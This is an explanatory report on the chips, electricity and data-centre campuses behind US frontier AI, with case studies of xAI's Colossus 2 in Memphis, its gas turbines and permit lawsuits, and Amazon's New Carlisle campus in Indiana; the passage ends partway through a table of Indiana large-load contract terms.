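# US frontier AI and its dependence on data centres, advanced chips and electricity

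## What frontier AI needs from chips, buildings and the grid

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, usually trained with the most computation. US companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train and run theirs on campuses, which are groups of neighbouring AI data-centre buildings with one owner or operator. The largest campuses cost tens of billions of dollars and draw as much electricity as a city. The chips in them come from very few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones that US firms buy, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory placed beside them.

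This dependence has become political at home and abroad. Within the United States, data centres compete with households and other businesses for power plants and power lines, and regulators must decide who pays for new ones. In foreign policy, the US government uses its hold over the chip supply chain to keep rival states, chiefly China, from gaining comparable computing power.

### Why a model needs a campus

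A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that actually followed, adjust each parameter to reduce the error, and repeat the process with the next batch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with two trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5×10²⁶ operations. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, took roughly that many, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation, money and power going into AI.

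Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far less computation and energy each time than training it. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that a chatbot's answer takes around 100 trillion operations and that a short exchange with a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Total energy use for inference is large because ChatGPT alone had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and because AI agents, which work through long tasks, use much more per request.

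Compute means the computing capacity of AI chips, or the amount of calculation done with them. One Nvidia H100, the industry's reference chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice sustains perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 40,000 years to train Grok 4, so developers split the work among many chips. Groups of chips process different slices of the text, and within a group each chip holds a different part of the model, because the whole model does not fit on one chip. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At the end of every step, the groups must combine their corrections before any can continue, so one slow link or failed chip can hold up thousands of others.

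A chip is therefore of little use by itself. It needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the chip and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Inference depends especially heavily on HBM because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer. The chip also needs fast network links to its neighbours. These work best over short distances, so engineers pack chips tightly. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI. That is about ten times as much power as a rack in an ordinary data centre uses.

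Air cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water. The water releases the heat outdoors, either in cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or through chillers that blow air over refrigerant coils. Emergency diesel generators stand around the buildings, along with a substation that connects the site to the grid. Some campuses, such as Colossus 2 in Memphis, also have their own gas turbines, while others, such as New Carlisle in Indiana, take their power from a utility.

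Campuses can be far from their users. A signal travels from Texas to New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Access to power determines the location, and developers have gone to places where they can get a lot of it quickly. They could also spread one training run over several distant campuses. Epoch AI notes that this is uncommon, though developers have shown that it works on smaller models.

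### One training run in numbers

A training run of 5×10²⁶ operations would take about 145 days on 100,000 H100s. Each chip would run at 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they would perform 4×10¹⁹ a second and finish in 12.5 million seconds.

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over time. A site that draws 140 megawatts (MW) for an hour uses 140 megawatt-hours (MWh). A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a thousand gigawatt-hours (GWh). At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the 100,000 chips draw 140 MW. Over 145 days they use about 490 GWh, roughly what 46,000 average American homes use in a year.

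The size of the run and the number of chips follow Grok 4. The rest are assumptions, some firmer than others.

- The 40% utilisation is a typical round figure. At 30% the run would take 193 days, and at 50% it would take 116.
- The speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second is the H100's rating for 16-bit numbers. Most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggests, and at that precision the chip's rating is 1.979×10¹⁵. With the same utilisation the run would end after 73 days and use about 245 GWh.
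- The 1.4 kilowatts match Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, which opened with about 100,000 H100s and 140 MW. They may be a little low. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives the chips' share of a site's power as about 40%, which implies 1.75 kilowatts per chip and some 610 GWh for the run.

So 490 GWh is right to within a factor of about two. A campus that draws one gigawatt in total, on the same assumptions, has room for about 714,000 H100s, and its owner can use them either to finish the same run sooner or to train something larger:

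| | 140 MW site | 1 GW campus, same run | 1 GW campus, same duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 100,000 | 714,000 | 714,000 |
| Operations | 5×10²⁶ | 5×10²⁶ | 3.6×10²⁷ |
| Days | 145 | 20 | 145 |
| Electricity | 490 GWh | 490 GWh | 3,500 GWh |

Real campuses do better than this because newer chips perform more operations per watt. But the final training run is only part of a developer's computing. Ostrovsky presents estimates that final runs made up less than a quarter of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

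Electricity is a small part of the cost of the run. Epoch AI estimates capital costs of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, so the 140 MW site costs around $4.2 billion. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI chips last five years. If the site's cost is spread over that period, the 145-day run accounts for about $330 million of it. The electricity for the run costs $29 million, assuming a price of $60 per MWh. By the same rough calculation, leaving the finished site idle for half a year would waste about $420 million, more than its electricity would cost over five years. Developers will therefore pay well above the usual price to get power early, and a higher electricity price alone will do little to slow them down.

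### How outsiders measure a campus

Companies seldom disclose what a data centre campus contains. Most public figures for individual sites come from Epoch AI, whose analysts infer them from what is visible outside the buildings.

Epoch AI first looks in satellite images for cooling equipment, which at this scale has to stand outdoors and appears as rows of boxes with fans. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, it has worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its floor space and the number and diameter of its fans. It multiplies this by the number of units to get the site's cooling capacity, then divides by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power, the electricity drawn by the computing equipment alone. Total site power also includes cooling and losses. To estimate it, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by the peak power usage effectiveness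 (peak PUE), which it assumes is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others, unless it has evidence about the particular site.

Permits can be used to check analysts' estimates. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so owners usually need an air-quality permit for them, and the application lists their number and size. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow stated in the permit gave nearly the same figure.

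After estimating power, the analysts estimate compute, using the type and number of chips if the owner has disclosed them. Otherwise they assume the building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months before it opened. They estimate the number of chips by dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of servers and networking. They then convert the result to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity, counting 1.979×10¹⁵ operations a second for each H100.

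The data centre with the most power may not have the most compute, because chips differ in efficiency. In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by IT power, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2, but ranked Colossus 2 first by compute, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents against about 820,000 for New Carlisle.

Roughly four in five of the IT power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site listed at 1,000 MW could easily have a true capacity of 750 or 1,300 MW, so a 10% difference between two campuses means little. The estimates can also be badly wrong when analysts misread an image. They once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW for a building far too small for that capacity. Amazon's standard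 buildings have no fans visible from above. Satellite images also don't show who is renting the chips inside. Epoch AI's database covers only about 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

All these figures are capacities, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity. Multiplying a campus's gigawatts by the 8,760 hours in a year therefore overstates its annual energy use.

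### National demand and its growth

US data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, which Smith and colleagues at the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published in June 2026. They expect 649 TWh, or 11.8%, in 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The report puts annual growth in consumption at 14% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, gives a higher present figure of 256 TWh, or 6%, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. Much of the gap may arise because the two figures cover different years, since 22% growth would bring the Berkeley figure to about 234 TWh in 2025.

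The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for the power industry, gives a similar range in *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026). Smith and colleagues start from forecasts of chip and server shipments, whereas EPRI starts from building projects and considers how many of them developers will finish. Data centres would use 9% of US electricity in 2030 if developers complete most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning, and 17% if they complete all of both and 30% of those in early planning.

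The two methods use different inputs and agree closely, which is some reason to believe them. But both inputs reflect what companies were ordering and announcing during a boom, and the Berkeley model leaves out grid power shortages that might stop companies from plugging the equipment in. Shipment forecasts are also unstable. Between editions of the data that Berkeley Lab buys, the number of AI chips expected for 2030 fell by as much as half, while expected revenue rose, because the industry was moving to fewer, more powerful chips.

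Forecasts in gigawatts are hard to compare with those in terawatt-hours. *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW by 2033* (Walton, 2026) reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects US data-centre demand to reach about 118 GW by 2030 and 207 GW by 2033. The Berkeley forecast of 649 TWh is equivalent to an average draw of 74 GW. But data-centre operators request far larger grid connections than they use on average, and if they use half, the same forecast implies 148 GW of connections. BloombergNEF's 118 GW is higher than Berkeley's average draw but lower than the connections it would imply.

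In February 2026 EPRI estimated that AI used 15–25% of data-centre electricity, or about 1% of all US electricity. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers alone to use 55% of data-centre electricity in 2030. They assume that most of this will go to inference, with training's share of AI servers' power falling from about 35% in 2024 to about 20% in 2030. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of global electricity demand, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The United States carries an unusually large part of this load, and its grid is large enough to do so. In November 2025 Epoch AI calculated that 30 GW of AI data centres would take about 5% of average US power generation and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

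The largest sites are growing faster than the total. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for compute at a single site had doubled about every seven months since August 2024, a factor of 3.3 a year. That rate is based on only ten record-holders, and each estimate has errors, so the true factor could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1. The record for IT power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, or a factor of 2.3 a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The difference is consistent with AI chips becoming roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year, which has slowed the growth in power but not come close to stopping it. Growth in these records is likely to pause, however. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to surpass Colossus 2 by much until the second half of 2027.

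Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's operating total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents out of about 16 million worldwide, Anthropic probably more than one million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The figures for Google and Meta are less certain because both companies also use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google rents many out to other firms. The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller developers' models, image and video generators, scientific software and much else.

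Frontier models account for only part of the rise in data-centre demand, but their share is growing each year. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been growing about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's compute, and their combined compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew threefold, they would hold around 80% of it within five years.

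Money may run out before then. Capital spending by five large technology companies passed $400 billion in 2025 and should rise by a further 75% in 2026, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, which would take it to more than $700 billion. Epoch AI puts worldwide AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. In June 2026 it expected capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, after which the companies would need savings or outside finance to keep building at that rate. A utility that builds a power plant for a campus is therefore taking a decades-long risk on an expansion that depends on investors' willingness to fund it.

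### Electricity bills and export licences

An American electricity bill has four main parts. The energy charge pays for the kilowatt-hours themselves, mostly fuel and the running of power plants. The capacity charge pays plants for promising to be available at peak demand, whether or not they run. The transmission charge covers high-voltage lines, and the distribution charge covers local wires and transformers. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, explains that in some regions the capacity charge is based on forecasts of future demand, so expected data centres can raise household bills before they are built. In other regions, generators earn money only for the electricity they deliver. A large new customer lowers everyone's share of the cost of the wires if the existing lines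 suffice, but can raise it if the utility has to build more.

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a particular country or buyer, or for a particular use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which AI chips need a licence and for which destinations. It can grant a licence, attach conditions to it or refuse it. Because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan, BIS also claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology. A licence requirement for shipments does not by itself cover remote access, the use of chips in another country's data centre over a network, because no goods cross a border.

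## Colossus 2 in Memphis: a campus with its own gas turbines

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest known AI data centre by power and compute. xAI began building it in early 2025. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI in 2026 and now owns the campus through its AI business, SpaceXAI. For its first year, the site got almost all its power from on-site generation, meaning power plants at or beside a campus that supply it directly. It did not get a high-voltage grid connection until November 2026.

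Epoch AI's current estimate of the site's IT power, dated 27 November 2026, is 1,246 MW, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The usual margin of error, a factor of 1.4, would put the true IT power between about 890 and 1,740 MW. Another Epoch AI figure, 946 MW, describes the campus in mid-June 2026, and the ranking that put New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2 was still based on it in November. Both figures are capacities, not average use. Epoch AI adds 20–50% for cooling and losses, so by the current estimate the whole site could draw roughly 1.5 to 1.9 GW.

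### Building the first gigawatt

The company started with existing buildings. The first, on Tulane Road in the Whitehaven district, covers about a million square feet and dates from 2023, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects. Another, a former logistics warehouse, is just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

Contractors were clearing land on Tulane Road by 28 February 2025. Less than eight months later the first cluster was running, with about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. By April 2026 the campus had a second cluster of 110,000 newer GB300s, and by mid-June it had another 220,000. These counts come from the filing SpaceX made before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) checks them against the cooling equipment visible in satellite and drone images.

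The table shows Epoch AI's estimates alongside the number of mobile gas turbines on site at each date. The turbine counts are based on an inventory in the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) with the company. The last two rows assume that turbines leave on the dates set in the order.

| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Mobile turbines | Rated output of turbines |
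|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | 18 | 405 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | 37 | 876 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 60 | 1,506 MW |
| 27 November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 58 | 1,486 MW |
| 25 February 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | 42 | 1,200 MW |

The campus's total site power, the measure Epoch AI uses to compare building times, passed one gigawatt between early April and mid-June 2026, 13 to 16 months after the land clearing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, found that xAI had built in six months what Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15 months to build at a rival site.

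Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the 946 MW in place in June at $35.8 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. That is $25–32 billion per gigawatt of total site power, in line with Epoch AI's general estimate of $30 billion. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an earlier draft of the filing gave a much lower figure for the first two clusters, $2.7 million per megawatt, which is about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The draft figure almost certainly leaves out the chips, since it implies a cost of $1.2 billion for the two clusters' 430 MW, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $18.6 billion.

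xAI built the Colossus sites to train and run its own model, Grok, but now rents much of their capacity to competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic took more than 300 MW at Colossus 1, the company's older Memphis site, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). Anthropic has also used Colossus 2 since June. For capacity at both sites it pays $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029, though either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Epoch AI lists the coding-tool company Cursor as another user of Colossus 2 and added the AI developer Reflection in November. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, which Robonomics, in *SpaceX*, works out at about $11.50 per chip-hour. With rents like these, a year's delay in getting power would cost the owner far more than the turbines did.

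### Turbines first, grid later

xAI had tried the method at Colossus 1, a former Electrolux factory. Utilities told Musk's team that power for its first cluster would take years, according to Cleanview, so the company brought in mobile gas generators in June 2024 and had chips running by September. The grid came afterwards. The supplier is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility that generates power for 10 million people in seven states and sells most of it through local companies such as Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW).

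TVA approved a power supply for Colossus 1 in November 2024. The public broadcaster LPM (2024) reported that TVA's chief executive, Jeff Lyash, said it had an obligation to serve the site but could set conditions. One condition was curtailment, an ordered reduction in a customer's use when the grid is short of power. xAI agreed to install batteries and to show that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request. By May 2025 the site was drawing 150 MW from the grid, and xAI had asked for another 150 MW. Once the first 150 MW arrived, xAI began removing about half of its temporary generators, Tom's Hardware reported.

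Colossus 2 needed several times as much power, and its site was poorly suited to generating it. Only a small domestic gas line serves the data centre, and Memphis residents were already protesting against the turbines at Colossus 1. In July 2025 xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant is on 114 acres six miles from the data centre, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, and medium-voltage lines carry its output across the state border. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

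Approval was fast. On 29 July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) wrote that turbines on trailers would count as "mobile sources", exempt from the usual air permit, if each stayed no more than twelve months. The first three arrived on 1 August. By the end of the month there were 18, rated at 405 MW in total, and the first cluster started up in October. The fleet then grew with the campus. Cleanview analysts counted 59 turbines in an image from mid-May 2026, one more than the state's inventory lists for that date. The fleet peaked in mid-July at 69 turbines and 1,776 MW.

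Many of these turbines are aircraft engines adapted to drive a generator. They are quick to install because they arrive nearly complete. But they are simple-cycle turbines, which don't use the heat in their exhaust, so they burn more gas per megawatt-hour than a large modern plant.

Batteries make such a supply workable by absorbing swings in demand that are too fast for a turbine to follow, which occur when thousands of chips start and pause together during training. They can also carry the load for a while if a turbine trips. Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reports 720 Tesla Megapacks in a satellite image from July 2026. Cleanview rates similar units at Colossus 1 at about one to two megawatts each, so 720 could deliver about 0.7 to 1.4 GW. The batteries have to be charged from the turbines or the grid.

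The Southaven plant is one of two planned sources of long-term power for the campus. In March 2026 Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines there, totalling 1.2 GW. None were on the site in mid-May, and by late July supply-chain problems had delayed some of them.

The campus's other source of power is TVA. In May 2025 MLGW was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, but the campus became a direct TVA customer instead. On 20 August 2026 TVA's board approved a request for more than 100 MW from MZX Tech, the SpaceXAI affiliate that owns the site. Until then SpaceXAI's two Memphis campuses together had received less than 160 MW from MLGW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). On 29 November Musk posted that a 500-kilovolt connection to TVA would bring almost a gigawatt more. The next day The Daily Memphian's *SpacesXSI connected to the TVA grid* reported that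 the link was official. TVA has not confirmed Musk's figure, and its board is known to have approved only the "more than 100 MW" requested in August.

The company needs both sources soon. By the end of December 2026, the mobile fleet should be down to 1,200 MW, less than the IT power already installed. Another 885 MW must go between late March and the end of May 2027, just after Epoch AI expects a third building to bring the campus to 1.5 GW of IT power. Unless the permanent turbines arrive by then or TVA supplies something close to what Musk described, some of the chips will have no electricity.

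### The fight over air permits

The dispute began at Colossus 1, where aerial photographs showed as many as 35 turbines. Environmental groups alleged that dozens had run without proper approval. In July 2025 the county issued a permit for 15 turbines. In May 2026, 12 remained, totalling about 198 MW.

The dispute in Southaven is over whether a turbine on a trailer is a mobile or a stationary source of pollution. The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit, with emissions limits, before a large stationary source is built. MDEQ treated the trailer-mounted turbines as mobile. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the plant, argues that federal law counts them as stationary because they cannot move under their own power.

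In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and MZX Tech, alleging that the companies had installed at least 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025. They estimated that the turbines could emit roughly 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which form smog. By October, as the turbine fleet grew, the estimate had risen to more than 5,000 tons a year, along with over 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by Earthjustice, a legal group that represents the NAACP. These are the plaintiffs' estimates of potential emissions, and measured emissions may be lower.

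The state's inventory gives the complaint some support. Only 14 of the 69 turbines have catalytic controls, which convert nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. According to the manufacturer's specifications, those 14 can meet the limits the state set for the permanent turbines. The other 55, which account for 87% of the rated output, control emissions less effectively by spraying purified water into the flame to cool it.

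In June 2026 residents also filed a proposed class action over noise, accusing the company of lowering their home values and quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

State regulators have sided with the company at each stage. The state's permit board approved the 41 permanent turbines unanimously, the Mississippi Free Press reported. After an appeal, the board upheld the permit at a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (2026). In the agreed order, signed on 30 July, the Commission on Environmental Quality declared that the mobile turbines broke no Mississippi permitting rule. In return, the company accepted a ban on further mobile turbines, a retirement date for each existing one and emissions tests on the 14 cleaner units. The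 commission let 13 of those 14 run past their twelve-month limit, until 31 December 2026, because the permanent turbines were late.

The US Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's suit, arguing that the government may dismiss a case that citizens bring under the Clean Air Act. The federal district court refused on 19 October. The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that it can dismiss such cases, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

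On 30 October Judge Debra M. Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. The company had argued that it relied on MDEQ's letter, and Brown agreed that the state had given xAI fair notice of its view. But she held that this view did not bind the court and that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). The ruling removes xAI's main defence but does not decide whether the company broke the law.

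xAI has fought hardest against a shutdown. When the NAACP asked for an emergency injunction in May, the company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without the turbines. Fines are a smaller threat. The plaintiffs seek up to $124,426 a day for each violation, so if a court counted each of the original 27 turbines as one violation a day, the penalty would be about $100 million a month, or 8% of what Anthropic pays.

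The suit was still pending in early December 2026. The last mobile turbine is due to retire on 14 July 2027, so a judgment after that date would come too late to prevent the pollution, though it could still lead to penalties.

### What on-site power spares other customers

Colossus 2 relied little on the grid in its first year, so TVA did not have to build a power plant for it and households did not have to share the cost of one. Politicians like the arrangement for that reason. At a White House event in March 2026, where technology companies promised to pay for their own electricity, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, committed xAI to developing 1.2 GW as the campus's primary power source, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

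SpaceXAI will build the lines and transformers it needs for its grid connection, so other customers should not pay for those, and TVA has said that Memphis rates should not be affected. But a utility that promises a customer almost a gigawatt must have enough power plants to supply it at peak demand. The cost of those plants depends on how much power TVA has agreed to deliver and how far SpaceXAI will cut its use when asked.

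At the same August meeting, TVA created a rate for data centres that it says is meant to protect consumers (TVA, 2026). The rate charges data centres about 10% more than before, with an extra charge on loads above 5 MW. WPLN, Nashville's public radio station, reported that board members approved it without questions after seeing a single slide. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that the 10% increase covers the cost of new plants.

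Turbines are also scarce, and each one used by a data centre is unavailable to a utility or factory. Solaris Energy Infrastructure, SpaceXAI's main rental partner, has committed about 1,140 MW, or 67% of its order book, to SpaceXAI. Even SpaceXAI has had to wait, with some of the permanent turbines already behind schedule four months after the permit. The mobile turbines may stay until 16 months after the permit.

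SpaceX agreed in April 2026 to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. Earlier in the year, it had signed for $925 million of additional turbines through 2029. Cleanview does not report the capacity of either purchase, so the price per kilowatt can't be calculated. The $2 billion is less than Anthropic pays SpaceX in two months' rent, and a utility that has to justify its spending to a regulator cannot easily outbid a buyer with that income.

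Gas supply is less of a constraint for a single campus. If the turbines convert a third of their fuel's energy into electricity, generating a steady gigawatt burns about 0.24 billion cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 0.2% of US production. That is too little to affect the national price, though it can strain a local pipeline.

In late October Musk announced two more data centres in Southaven (Harress, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, 2026). SpaceX now expects about 13 GW of capacity in 2027, of which 3.6 GW is already under construction (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, *Elon Is Doing It Again*, 2026). If similar turbines supplied all 13 GW, they would burn close to 3% of the country's gas, which would have some effect on everyone who heats with gas or buys electricity made from it.

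## New Carlisle in Indiana: a campus supplied by a utility

Amazon has built a campus on former farmland near New Carlisle, in northern Indiana, and Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models there. A local utility, Indiana Michigan Power (I&M), supplies the electricity, so the site does not depend on its own turbines the way Colossus 2 did. Amazon also designed the campus's AI chips, which are called Trainium.

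Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) puts the campus at 1,037 MW of IT power and about 818,000 H100-equivalents of compute. It ranks second in power by late November 2026, behind Colossus 2, and third in compute, behind Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas.

### The buildings and the chips in them

Contractors began clearing land in February 2024. Seven buildings were running by June 2025 and sixteen by March 2026. With 20% added for cooling and losses, the site's total power passed one gigawatt in early 2026, about two years after clearing began. Colossus 2 took 13 to 16 months, but xAI started there with existing buildings, so the wait for grid power explains at most part of the difference.

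Analysts judge progress from the roofs and generators, because Amazon cools the buildings with outside air and there are no cooling towers to count. The evidence is strongest for the first seven buildings, because the head of Amazon's cloud business said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. It is much weaker for buildings 17 and 18, where the surrounding equipment was unfinished in the latest satellite image, from 3 June 2026. Epoch AI counts them as operating from October, based on a rule of thumb for how long such work takes. Without these two buildings, the campus has 910 MW.

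At the same number of chips per megawatt, the first sixteen buildings hold about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI's figures give buildings 17 and 18 almost 40% more compute per megawatt. Epoch AI uses the same rate for planned buildings with the newer Trainium3, so it appears to assume that buildings 17 and 18 also use Trainium3.

Amazon plans 14 more buildings, which Epoch AI expects to bring the campus to 1,925 MW of IT power and 1.75 million H100-equivalents in early 2028. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) gives a final power draw of 2.2 GW, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure once cooling and losses are included. The date is less certain, because Epoch AI counts 22 months forward from May 2026, when it says foundations were visible, but its note on the June image describes bare ground.

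New Carlisle is the largest known part of Project Rainier, a group of Amazon sites that serve Anthropic. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi, and that most of them were doing inference. About half of the chips were at New Carlisle.

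### A utility that has to double in size

I&M, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), has about 482,000 customers in Indiana. Before the data centres arrived, their combined demand peaked at about 2,800 MW. Utility Dive reported in February 2025 that I&M expected the peak to exceed 7,000 MW by 2030. The finished campus alone would need 2,200 MW, nearly four-fifths of the earlier peak. Google is also building in Fort Wayne. By autumn 2025, I&M had signed contracts for about 3,400 MW of large loads, which are customers big enough to affect grid planning.

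The Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission's *Order of the Commission* (2026), issued in January, cites a smaller rise in peak demand of 99.5% between 2025 and 2030. Amazon's first buildings were already running in 2025, which probably explains much of the difference.

Before connecting such a customer, a utility studies whether its lines can carry the load and what it must add. Amazon chose New Carlisle partly for its access to transmission lines, according to TelcoNews, and I&M worked with Amazon on the high-voltage equipment. I&M plans local lines, while PJM, which operates the grid and wholesale power market in 13 states and Washington, D.C., plans regional ones. After the study, the customer signs a supply contract for a stated capacity, and the utility must have enough generation to cover that capacity at peak demand, plus a reserve.

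Many utilities buy that assurance in PJM's capacity auction. I&M instead has to show that it owns or has contracts with enough power plants. It told the commission that it needed about 6,900 MW of additional capacity between 2025 and 2030, which it is seeking from several sources.

- An existing plant at Lawrenceburg, Indiana, provides 697 MW under a contract for capacity alone, according to the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2024). I&M pays for the plant's availability and gets its energy elsewhere.
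- In January 2026 the commission let I&M seek up to 3,000 MW of gas generation and other plants that can run on demand, and up to 1,500 MW of solar, wind and batteries. The 3,000 MW limit assumed approval of a separate contract for Google to supply some capacity itself.
- In July 2026 I&M applied to build a 1,520 MW gas plant at Rockport, the site of coal units it is preparing to retire. Indiana Michigan Power (2026) expects a decision in early 2027 and operation in summer 2030.
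- In October 2026 AEP, Amazon and the reactor developer X-energy agreed to explore a 960 MW nuclear project in Indiana. Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract covering the cost of building and running it, according to Walton (2026), in *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy*.

A 2025 state law shortens the process. The commission first sets limits for a whole programme of new plants, and if it does not decide within 90 days, the programme counts as approved. It then examines each plant's cost and whether the plant is needed. Rockport will still open more than three years after Amazon's first eighteen buildings. Until it does, I&M has to rely on existing plants, contracts and market purchases, so the campus adds to demand for power that other utilities also want.

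### Indiana's large-load terms

I&M's greatest risk is that it builds for a customer who leaves or uses much less power than planned. In July 2024 it asked for 20-year contracts with customers above 150 MW. In November it agreed to shorter terms in a settlement with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the state's consumer advocate and Citizens Action Coalition, a watchdog group. The commission approved the settlement in February 2025 with one change.

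The terms apply to new or expanded sites with at least 70 MW of contract capacity, or 150 MW across one company's sites. The table compares them with I&M's earlier terms, using figures from Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Ratepayer advocates hail ‘landmark’ settlement with data centers, utility company* (2024).

| | Earlier terms | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum contract | 2 years | 12 years, plus up to 5 years to build up demand |
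| Minimum billing demand | 60% | 80% |
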